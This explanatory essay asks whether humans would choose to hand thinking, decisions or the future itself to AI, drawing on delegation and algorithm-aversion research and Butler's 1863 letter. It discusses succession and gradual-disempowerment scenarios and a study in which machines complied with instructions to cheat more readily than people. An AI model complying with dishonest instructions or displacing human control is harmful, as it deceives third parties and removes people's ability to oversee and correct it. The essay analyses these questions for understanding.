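# Would humans choose to replace their own intelligence with artificial intelligence?

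## What would it mean for humans to choose replacement by AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people when it takes over a function that humans performed, which may be as small as adding up a bill or as large as deciding the future of the human species. Whether humans would choose such replacement is a question about what they would accept if they had a say. The more common question is whether AI will become able to do what humans do. People may not have a say, and the term "displacement" covers any loss of their roles or influence to AI, whether or not they chose it.

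The question has become practical because AI may soon be able to take over most of what people do. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, forecasts that AI will probably start to automate AI research within the next year or two, and that this could soon lead to billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people.

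### Three levels of replacement

The nearest level is an individual's thinking. Suppose a tenant whose landlord has kept her deposit asks a chatbot to explain her rights and draft a letter. This is cognitive offloading, which means using something outside one's head, such as a shopping list, to reduce the mental work a task needs. The tenant decided that the letter was worth sending, she can check it against her lease, and she can still write the next one herself.

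The next level is human authority over decisions. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, imagines a case in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views and not the company's. A firm's AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital better than human competitors who use AI as an aid. Human involvement only slows the business down, so the owners have a powerful incentive to "take their hands off the wheel". Doing so would be delegation, which means knowingly assigning decisions to AI, with or without the power to take them back. The owners would probably keep some of that power, since they still own the firm and could reinstate a manager, though they would then lose business to rivals who did not.

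Finally, humans could give up their place as the species that shapes the future. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) discusses a proposal by the essayist Scott Alexander. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning roughly that it had the aims they would want it to have, Alexander would let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity, with a prompt such as "please arrange the world as you see fit". People might live on in great comfort under such an AI, but this would still be succession, meaning that AI replaces humanity as the main shaper of the future, whether or not humans go extinct.

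We can't infer from the tenant's conduct whether she would accept Alexander's arrangement. She chose the goal herself and delegated only the means, in a matter that was hers to delegate. If the letter is bad, she loses an afternoon and perhaps a deposit. An AI that arranges the world would also choose the goals, on behalf of people who never agreed to it, and possibly nobody would still have the power to stop it. She may be relaxed about the chatbot precisely because she stays in charge of it, in which case her reason for accepting the first level is a reason to refuse the third. The inference also fails in the other direction, since somebody could want a wise AI to steer civilisation and still insist on doing their own thinking.

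The levels may still affect one another. A person who stops drafting letters could become worse at judging them, and a public that cannot judge its advisers' work holds authority in name only. Because this is a claim about how habits change people over time, a survey that finds people content with their chatbots neither supports nor refutes it.

### Who chooses, and how

It is misleading to say that "humans" would choose replacement, because the species has no procedure for choosing anything. The tenant chooses for herself, while the owners of Ball's firm choose under pressure from competitors. A laboratory chooses what to build, but its own staff may dislike where that leads. Teslo met a man working at one of the big AI laboratories who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told her that this was not his preferred outcome, but that superintelligence could no longer be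 stopped.

States can also choose. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation and not a forecast, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026) argues that the choice belongs to a majority, and that American voters and their representatives should take control from the companies now experimenting with dangerous AI. But a majority could also choose replacement. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, an older New Atlantis essay on advocates of a world after biological humanity, concedes that refusal may be hard if most people come to desire what those advocates promise. A minority would then lose its place in the world through a vote, so humans would have chosen replacement, but not all of them.

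Humans could also choose replacement in different ways. Alexander's prompt would be one deliberate act on a particular date, and people could argue about it beforehand. Ball's firm would be one of many small steps. Each set of owners decides only about its own company, but if owners throughout the global economy make the same choice, competition drives humans to forfeit their primacy over commerce without anyone having decided on that outcome. When the same thing happens to human influence over society at large, it is called gradual disempowerment. A few people might also act for everyone, and then who decides matters more than whether they do it in one act or many steps. Teslo finds it hard to see at what point most of humanity would consent to a handover of this kind.

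Whether any of this amounts to choosing depends on whether there was an alternative. Ball told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that the AI industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry "share the intuition that it is inevitable", though they do not agree that it is good. This is one insider's impression, and Teslo's conversations, which suggest the same thing, come from her first three weeks in San Francisco. Still, expecting an outcome is different from choosing it. If thousands of engineers and investors each act on the expectation that AI will take over, and it does, the result may be an outcome that hardly any of them preferred.

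### Stated, revealed and considered preferences

Even one person with a real alternative can have several different preferences. Imagine a man who tells a pollster that he would always want a doctor, not software, to judge whether a mole is cancerous. This is his stated preference, what he says he wants when asked. A year later he finds a mole on his arm. The dermatologist has a six-week waiting list and an app on his phone can give an answer in a minute, so he uses the app. His revealed preference, what his choice suggests he wants given the options he had, now appears to favour software. Suppose he then spends a weekend studying the error rates of both and talking to patients who have used each. He might conclude that software should read every photograph and a doctor should see every doubtful case. This would be his considered preference, what he would want after good information and reflection,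 and it differs from both his stated and revealed preferences.

"Choose" is the easiest term to misread. A man who chose an app today over a doctor in six weeks might have gone to the doctor if one had been free the next morning, so his choice is poor evidence that he prefers software to doctors as such. The same caution applies to any figure on how many people use AI for something.

Stated preferences have their own weaknesses. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, review research on public attitudes, mostly from North America and Europe, and caution that what people think differs from how they feel and does not translate directly into how they act. Answers also depend heavily on how and when pollsters ask the question. The review draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023, the vast majority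 of which ask what people know and believe about AI rather than how they feel or act. Considered preferences are even rarer, because few people have had both the information and the time to form them. Deliberative exercises, in which participants learn about a subject and discuss it before giving a view, come closer to measuring these preferences than polls can.

The kinds of evidence also differ across the three levels. People use chatbots every day, so researchers can observe plenty of behaviour at the level of individual thinking. Nobody has ever been offered succession, so there are no revealed preferences to study at that level, only statements about an imagined future.

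### Two arguments about what people would do

Two short arguments lead to opposite expectations. One starts from loyalty to humans, and may go by the name of the preference argument:

1. People prefer their own kind: they would rather have humans than AI think, decide and shape the future.
2. What people prefer steers what happens.
3. Therefore replacement by choice is unlikely.

The other starts from performance and price, and is the efficiency argument:

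1. People hand over whatever AI does better and more cheaply.
2. AI will do most things better and more cheaply.
3. Therefore people will hand over most things.

Some prominent AI developers express the loyalty that the preference argument relies on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared his company "unapologetically on Team Humanity", in remarks quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Ball goes further, calling his own attitude "human chauvinism" and arguing that humans are entitled to keep running things because they built society and civilisation. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* accepts the conclusion but objects that Ball cannot defend human primacy without some account of virtue or value. That objection concerns whether the preference is justified, while the argument requires only that people have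 it. Two executives of one AI company are weak evidence that they do. Some people dissent, including successionists, who hold that succession by a suitable AI would be good or that people should bring it about, though Teslo does not think their view is common.

The claim that preferences steer outcomes has held so far, but it may not continue to. Ball points out in *These Parchment Barriers* that rulers have always needed soldiers willing to serve and workers willing to pay taxes, so their power has depended on the cooperation of a great many people. Autonomous machines could do the work of soldiers and police officers, and data centres could supply the revenue. Such a state might no longer need its people's consent, and their preferences, however strong, might then change very little. Even if both of the argument's premises are true, its conclusion covers only replacement by choice, so AI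 could still displace people who would have refused.

The first premise of the efficiency argument is too strong. People still play chess, although a phone plays it better and for almost nothing, because they want to play. The premise is more plausible if it is limited to cases where people want only the result, as the tenant did with her letter.

Commentators disagree sharply about whether AI is about to exceed human intelligence. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* rejects the idea as unsupported by any realistic understanding of the technology. *Is This the Singularity?*, by contrast, cites Anthropic's report that its own models wrote 80% of its new code in May 2026, and OpenAI's announcement that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Both are companies' claims about their own products, and they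 cover only coding and mathematics. Still, they make the idea harder to flatly deny than it was a few years ago.

The step from "most things" to succession also has a gap, because a person might hand over ninety-nine tasks in a hundred and keep one, deciding what the other ninety-nine are for. To reach succession, one would have to add that AI is also better at setting aims, and that people would agree on what "better" means there.

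Both conclusions could therefore be true, since people might pass nearly all their work to AI and still refuse to let it choose their future. The arguments conflict only where AI is better and cheaper but some people would still prefer a human. The outcome in those cases depends on how much quality or money people will give up to have a human, which researchers can measure.

### Samuel Butler's machines

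Both lines of thought are older than electronic computers. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that Samuel Butler, an English writer who spent four years in New Zealand, got a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed Cellarius. Butler proposed that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. People keep the useful machines, improve them, and give them ever more power to regulate themselves. He predicted that this power would one day be to machines what intellect has been to humans, and that over the ages man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

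Butler expected the machines to be kind masters, since they would still depend on people to build, feed and repair them. He described machines succeeding humans without wiping them out, through small steps that each seemed an improvement. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that anyone who called this impossible would prove that people were already enslaved and "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage". The word "acquiescent" is awkward for the question of choice, because it can describe people who are content as well as people who have given up.

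Butler enlarged the piece in 1865 and worked it into his novel *Erewhon*, which appeared in March 1872. In a preface he denied that the chapters on machines were meant to ridicule Darwin, as some reviewers had supposed. The chapters reproduce *The Book of the Machines*, a treatise by a scholar of the imaginary country Erewhon. The scholar fears the speed at which machines are changing, rather than any existing machine, and wants people to check their progress while they still can. He also considers the objection that man will always be master because any machine that fails to serve him dies out. His answer, which is close to the efficiency argument, is that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master", because those who use machinery wherever it pays do best, at least materially, and so its hold on them grows.

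The Erewhonians then destroy most of their machines to preserve their humanity, as the preference argument would lead one to expect. The New Atlantis treats this as the obvious response. In the novel, this response involves a civil war between machinists and anti-machinists that is said to have killed half the population. The anti-machinists fought with every improvement in weaponry they knew of and invented several more.

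## When do people hand decisions to AI?

Years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, psychologists were measuring how much accuracy people give up to have a human decide. Their experiments used simple statistical formulas, such as one that predicts a student's success from test scores and work experience. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies in which such formulas outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. People often kept trusting the human anyway, and the researchers wanted to know when.

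### Aversion and appreciation

In one experiment, participants played an admissions officer at a business school. They read the files of real applicants and forecast each one's eventual percentile in the class. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Some participants first saw how 15 of their own forecasts turned out, some saw 15 of the model's, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten more forecasts would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. Each forecast that came close earned them a dollar.

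People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it. This cost them money: in the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average and the participants' own only $1.38. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. The pattern held when the task was to rank American states by their number of airline passengers, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

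Algorithm aversion means choosing a human's judgment over an algorithm's even though the algorithm is at least as accurate. Researchers explain it by how people react to mistakes. A driver who picks a slow route thinks little of it, but may stop trusting a satnav that picks the same route. In the experiments, people lost confidence in the model after seeing it err, but mostly kept their confidence in the human forecaster even after larger errors.

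Errors only partly explained participants' reluctance to bet on the model. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human still bet on the human, so the model had to seem better to be chosen. Participants were also more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves. That comparison is between two separate experiments, but it suggests that people resist an algorithm more when it would replace their own judgment.

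Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported in *Algorithm appreciation* that people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Participants made an estimate, such as how popular a song would become, and could revise it after receiving the advice. The effect weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate.

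These results conflict less than the two labels suggest. Logg's participants had usually not seen the algorithm fail, and they made the final estimate themselves, whereas Dietvorst's had to give up their forecasts altogether. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic* (2024) supports this reading. Two lines of forecasting research had reached different conclusions about how feedback affects people's trust in algorithms, and the difference disappeared when participants in both chose a forecaster instead of taking advice from one.

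*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which participants were considerably more willing to use an algorithm's forecasts if they could adjust them, even by only a little. Allowing larger adjustments made little further difference. Participants seem to have wanted some say over the result. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pools 32 experiments on ways of reducing algorithm aversion and finds that such measures have a modest positive effect on average.

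### Where the dispute stands

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, have since pooled 287 experimental results from 61 publications, covering about 119,000 people. Each result compares how people responded to AI and to a human doing the same job. The average difference was −0.15 standard deviations, slightly favouring the human. At that difference, a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human about 46% of the time. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, found a similar average of −0.21 across 440 results, and argue that resistance to AI is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

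Individual results in Li's collection vary widely, from −2.04 to +1.53, so people strongly reject AI in some settings and strongly prefer it in others. People were less accepting when a task involved moral judgment or sensitive personal information. They were also less accepting of AI that would act with little or no human intervention than of AI that would only advise, by about a third of a standard deviation. Acceptance has risen slowly over the years in which the studies appeared.

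Capability mattered more than any other reliably measured feature of the AI. When participants saw the AI as more capable than a human, acceptance was almost half a standard deviation higher, more than enough to offset the average reluctance. But only 21 of the 287 results come from such cases. In most of the others, participants had no particular reason to think the AI was better, so those who preferred the human may have been making a sensible guess about quality rather than showing algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

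MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes another meta-analysis, of 163 studies, in which Jackson Lu of MIT and his co-authors tried to reconcile the findings of 2015 and 2019. They proposed that people prefer AI when they think it more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for attention to them as individuals. When both conditions held, people leaned towards AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and when either failed, they leaned towards humans by 0.50. MIT Sloan gives forecasting a product's sales and dating a painting as tasks where people tend to favour AI.

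On this evidence, people have neither a general aversion to algorithms nor a general liking for them. It is still unclear how much of their reluctance comes from believing that AI performs worse and how much from disliking reliance on it even when it performs well. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) describes an experiment designed to separate the two. Participants evaluated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them, and did not systematically favour the human answers. However, evaluating an answer is very different from giving up a decision. The belief that AI performs worse should fade as AI improves and people notice, but a dislike of relying on it might persist, so the preference argument has to rest on that dislike.

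### The price of keeping control

Economists can put a figure on this kind of attachment. Suppose a woman can invest some money herself, with an expected return of 90, or let software invest it, with an expected return of 100. She knows both figures and invests it herself. Her control premium is the 10 she gives up in expectation, a tenth of what delegating would have brought. If she had wrongly believed that her own choices would return 105, she would have done the same thing, but out of overconfidence rather than a wish for control. Experimenters therefore have to find out what people believe about their chances before calling the loss a control premium.

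In an experiment reported in *The Control Premium* (2014), by David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler, participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They separately estimated how likely each was to succeed. Based on those estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56% of the time if they cared only about money. They did so 65% of the time, and the average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

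In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz let each participant keep a decision about a project or delegate it to another person. Participants stated the minimum effort that person would have to promise to make delegating worthwhile. At that level of effort, keeping and delegating should be equally attractive. The researchers then turned each option into a lottery with the same odds and prizes as the original, but with nobody in control, and asked participants how much each lottery was worth to them. On average, participants valued the lottery that matched delegating about 17% more, which means they had required a noticeably better payoff before giving up the decision.

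Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez, Cass Sunstein and Tali Sharot extended the finding to losses in *The Intrinsic Value of Choice* (2017). Participants in a simple choice task kept decisions for themselves more often than was good for their earnings, whether they stood to win or lose money. Overconfidence didn't explain this, and the participants seemed to know they were making poor financial choices.

In the first two experiments, people paid to keep a decision from another person, so a distaste for machines can't explain the premium. These experiments don't show whether people would pay more to keep a decision from AI.

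The size of the premium matters for the efficiency argument. If people will give up 10 or 15% to stay in control, an AI that decides slightly better than they do won't persuade them to hand over decisions, but one that decides twice as well probably will. This assumes that a premium measured with small sums in a laboratory also applies to large decisions. A patient choosing a treatment might give up far more to stay in control, or far less because a bad decision would do more harm.

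The experiments on adjustable algorithms suggest that a company could overcome people's reluctance to give up control by letting them keep a little of it. If being able to adjust a forecast by a few points satisfies most people, the company could let its software determine nearly everything else, and its customers would still feel in charge of decisions they hardly influence.

### What people say they would delegate

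*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) covers more ordinary decisions than forecasting grades for a dollar. Between April and July 2026, the researchers surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before, recruiting them through their own networks and an online survey platform. They wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, from booking travel to support in emotional distress, and each respondent judged one scenario from every area. The main question was how much of the task respondents would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

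Most answers fell between the extremes, with people wanting AI to do nothing in 16% of cases and everything in 15%. Travel had the highest average score (2.40), followed by communication (2.37), learning (2.26), household management (2.09) and personal finance (2.07). Work, physical health and creative work all averaged just under 2. Mental health was well below the rest at 1.51, and nearly a third of answers there ruled out AI altogether. Personal finance divided people, with an above-average share of answers at both ends of the scale.

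Respondents also rated how much they would trust AI, a human worker, or a team of the two to complete each task, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). AI alone averaged 3.02, human workers 3.41, and the team 3.43. Respondents therefore trusted the team more than AI alone, but hardly more than a human alone. They seem to have attributed the team's reliability to the human.

Trust was also the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust in the AI was associated with wanting almost half a point more automation. People also wanted more automation if they were happy for the AI to lead, had already used AI for that task or expected to save money. They wanted less if they worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling. Respondents expressed plenty of privacy worries about their finances and mental health, but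 these made no measurable difference once the other factors were in the model.

The link with fulfilment fits the earlier example of chess, since better software doesn't remove this reason for refusing. In this survey, however, it was much weaker than the link with trust. These links are all correlations. Using AI for a task may make people want more automation, but people who already wanted automation are also more likely to have tried it.

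Most respondents also wouldn't pay much to automate these tasks. Respondents would pay a median of $10 once or $5 a month to automate one, and in nearly three in ten cases they would pay nothing. These amounts may be low partly because many AI services are already free.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked people to describe how they would want the AI to work. They conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of a task while a human keeps oversight or the final say. One respondent wanted an AI to manage a health condition "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Another would let it find an appointment time but not confirm it without permission. In about two thirds of usable answers, people asked for help or collaboration, and in nearly half they asked the AI to do the job itself. In a quarter, they asked for both.

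Only 8.8% explicitly kept a right of review, approval or override, which is weak evidence that people in general want the final authority. The figure may be too low, because the question didn't mention authority and many people probably assume they could step in. Or it may be too high as a guide to the public, because the survey didn't put this question to people who wanted no automation, some of whom would never trust an AI with the final say.

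The figures also describe people who are already fairly comfortable with AI. About 62% of respondents had a positive attitude to it, and 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it.

### Less acceptance after ChatGPT

People with no particular interest in AI may feel differently, and they may have become warier as it spread. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares two representative surveys of Swiss adults, one of 1,514 people in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT's launch that November, and one of 1,488 people in July and August 2023. Both surveys used the same questions about seven decisions: spotting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, making a medical diagnosis, choosing whom to interview for a job, stopping a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner.

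Averaged over all seven, the share who found a decision by AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, while the share who found it definitely acceptable fell from 13% to 10%. The researchers also asked who should decide:

| Who should make the decision | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Only a human | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| A human, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| AI, with a human checking | 30.0% | 26.1% |
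| Only AI | 7.9% | 6.7% |

In 2023, two thirds of answers still favoured some mixture of human and AI. That share had fallen, mostly because fewer people wanted AI to decide under human supervision. Very few had ever wanted AI to decide alone. The stakes mattered a great deal, since only about 3% would accept AI stopping a patient's therapy without human oversight. Acceptance was also among the lowest for releasing prisoners, though support for AI in government can't be judged well from one kind of ruling.

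Two surveys 17 months apart can't establish that ChatGPT caused the change. By the second, 96% of respondents had heard of it and almost half had tried it, and Swiss media coverage of AI had grown sharply. People may have learned about real weaknesses in AI, or become generally alarmed by the news. Respondents with university degrees barely changed their views, while those with less education became more critical. The second survey is also three years old, and AI has changed a lot since.

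People could become more willing to take advice from AI while becoming less willing to let it make decisions about them. This could explain why the Swiss decline seems to contradict the slow rise in acceptance that Li and colleagues found. Experiments often test whether someone would take an AI's recommendation, for example when choosing a product, whereas the Swiss questions are about whether AI should rule on a person's loan, job or freedom.

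### Distrust of humans, and distance from blame

People weigh more than accuracy and control, and some want AI for reasons that have little to do with how well it performs. An employee who believes her manager promotes his friends might prefer to leave promotions to software, even mediocre software, because it has no personal ties to the candidates.

*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) proposes that people turn to AI when they distrust other people, which it calls "deferred trust". In 30 imagined situations, 55 Colombian undergraduates chose whom they would turn to for guidance: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. The situations ranged from wondering when someone invented the light bulb to wanting revenge. Students chose the adult 35% of the time and the chatbot 28%, favouring AI on factual questions and people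 on social and moral ones. Students with less trust in priests, peers and adults picked the chatbot more often, but this association doesn't show that distrust drove them to AI. The study is exploratory, and its small sample came from one university and included 45 women.

People can also turn to an algorithm because they want neutral advice, even if they don't distrust people in general. *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making* (Ulqinaku, Cakanlar and Sarial Abi) reports five studies in which consumers resisted algorithmic recommendations less when deciding with someone else than when deciding alone, because they wanted a neutral source. For example, a couple choosing a holiday might reject advice from his brother and her best friend, and use an algorithm instead because it has no ties to either of them.

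In both cases people choose AI over the particular humans available to them. The employee might well prefer a fair manager to the software. If so, her choice has more to do with her firm than with AI, and better human institutions could reverse it.

People may also value AI because it puts some distance between them and an act they would be ashamed of. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others left the reporting to a machine, and their honesty depended heavily on how they instructed it. When they only had to set a goal, anywhere from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, and never had to tell the machine to lie, more than four in five chose some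 dishonesty.

The experiments also compared machines with human agents told to cheat. The machines were far more likely to comply with fully dishonest instructions, though participants did not always request more cheating from machines than from humans. An employee may refuse to falsify a figure, so a dishonest employer would have a reason to prefer software even if it did the rest of the job no better.

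Participants cheated more when they delegated to a machine, whether they chose to or had to. This is strong evidence about what people do once they delegate but weaker evidence about why they delegate, since a machine can distance people from an act even when they didn't seek that distance. Delegating to a machine doesn't always protect people from blame. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting another human. A doctor who fears a complaint may therefore avoid software, even if a dishonest salesman would welcome the distance it provides.

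### What imagined choices leave out

Much of this evidence comes from people imagining a decision. Wheeler and colleagues asked about AI agents that their respondents weren't using, and warn that preferences may change once people experience real errors, benefits and costs. The wider literature has the same problem, since only 7 of the 287 results that Li and colleagues pooled came from real-world settings.

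People's answers about imagined choices may overstate or understate how much they would delegate. In the same meta-analysis, acceptance was higher when participants could earn extra money by performing well, so people with something at stake may delegate more than they say they would. But once other differences between the studies were taken into account, acceptance was lower when measured by what people did than by the attitudes they expressed. It would therefore be a mistake to correct every survey in the same direction.

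Survey scenarios also leave out circumstances that decide many real cases. The man with the mole turned to an app because of a waiting list, but few surveys include one. They rarely mention a competitor who has already automated, or an employer who has bought the software and expects staff to use it. A woman who tells a survey that she wants to approve every appointment might read the first ten requests carefully and then approve the rest without looking, so that she still has the final authority she asked for but no longer uses it.

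Repetition can also change which adviser people choose. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* points out that most evidence on algorithm aversion comes from single decisions, although people now consult algorithms repeatedly. In the first of its five studies, which together had 1,351 participants, people with experience of the task tended to recommend the option that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. People could therefore come to prefer an AI that does slightly better than a human on most days but very badly on a few, and a survey about a single decision would miss this. Records of what people ask of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, show real choices rather than imagined ones, but they cover only people who have already decided to use it.

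## Do people let AI do their thinking, and would they give up their own?

People usually know when they have handed a decision to someone else, but they can hand over thinking without noticing, because they tend to do it in small pieces within a task they still regard as their own. For example, a student may write every word of her essay but accept a chatbot's assurance that her argument works without ever judging it herself.

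### How people decide to offload

Cognitive offloading is much older than AI, and psychologists have closely studied its use for memory. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, used a computer game in which participants clear numbered circles from a box and have to remember that a few belong on a particular side. A participant can rely on memory and earn 10 points for each of these circles she gets right, or set reminders and earn fewer points per circle. Suppose she gets 60% right from memory and all of them with reminders. Memory then earns her an average of 6 points per circle, so reminders are worth using only if they earn her more than 6.

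Players of such games consistently use reminders too often, even when they lose points or money by doing so. One cause is that they underrate their memory. People with less confidence set more reminders, whether or not their memory is worse. But *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* describes an experiment in which easy practice rounds and positive feedback made one group overconfident. Overconfidence alone would have led these people to set too few reminders, but they still set too many. They probably also wanted to avoid the effort of remembering.

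People can learn to choose better. Ngai and Gilbert gave some participants five practice rounds in which they predicted how well they would remember and then learned how well they had done. Afterwards they judged their memory more accurately and made better choices about reminders. Making predictions without feedback didn't help.

A chatbot's usefulness is harder to judge than a reminder's, because people have to guess how good its answer will be and how long it will take to get. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 participants and 24 small tasks, such as naming an Olympic medallist or adding 27 and 56. One group was asked whether they would rather do each task alone or with AI, and chose AI 33% of the time. Another group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it 47% of the time. On the easier tasks, the figures were 20%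 and 38%. For five of the tasks, hardly anyone in the first group said they would use AI, but between 21% and 54% of the second group did. Because the groups were made up of different people, the results show a gap between what people in general say and do, but can't identify any individual's mistake.

Participants also expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. On the easy tasks, it made them about 10 seconds slower. They predicted their unaided times well, but tasks done with AI took twice as long as they expected, largely because they had to write a prompt. An assistant that already had access to the task would remove much of this delay, so the mistake about time may not last, and people would then have a better reason to offload tasks to AI.

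People use tools to save effort as well as time. When Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to work with or without AI, those with AI reported less mental effort, though the difference was smaller than people had predicted. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) also found that AI made tasks feel easier without making them quicker. Someone who accepts a delay of a few seconds to avoid a little effort may be getting what she wants.

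Using AI also made people more likely to use it again. Participants told to use AI for their first two tasks chose it for 44.5% of later easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also more likely to believe that AI was faster, so experience with it didn't correct that mistake. All of this happened within a single session, so it doesn't establish a lasting habit.

### Checking an answer or adopting it

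Two people ask a chatbot whether they can deduct home office costs on their taxes, and it tells both that they can. One looks up the rule, finds that it covers only the self-employed, and leaves the deduction out. The other claims the deduction without checking. Both offloaded the question to the chatbot, but only the first thought about whether the answer was right.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the second person's behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They tested it with puzzles that have an intuitive but wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

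In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it a little over half the time. When they did, they followed its answer in 92.7% of cases when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong.

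| Condition | Share of puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, giving right answers | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, giving wrong answers | 31.5% |

The 79.8% figure covers only cases in which people asked the chatbot. It also includes people who would have got the puzzle wrong anyway, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of first. More than half of the answers were wrong even without a chatbot. The fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm from bad advice, and it is still large.

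People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which persisted when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. People who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it, which makes it hard for them to catch mistakes they have adopted from AI.

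Whether people check a chatbot's answers depends partly on their incentives and feedback. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and were told after every puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among participants who got neither payment nor feedback. Because the same participants got both, the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Evidently, many of the participants who got neither could have checked the answers but didn't bother. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes.

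Following an adviser without checking can also be sensible. A person who has asked a chatbot a hundred questions and found it right nearly every time would waste effort working out every answer herself. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system may be the best policy in many settings. The chatbot in their experiments was wrong far more often than its users had reason to expect, so the results show what happens when people misplace their trust but provide little evidence of how often they do.

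### Thinking at work and at school

Outside the laboratory, the evidence is weaker but points in the same direction. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 office and professional workers and collected 936 examples of how they used AI. Workers reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. Many said they spent less effort finding information and more verifying what the AI gave them. These findings rely on people's own accounts, and people can't easily report thinking they skipped.

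In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues tried to observe directly whether people let AI do their thinking. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is coordinated. In the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 people in each of the other groups.

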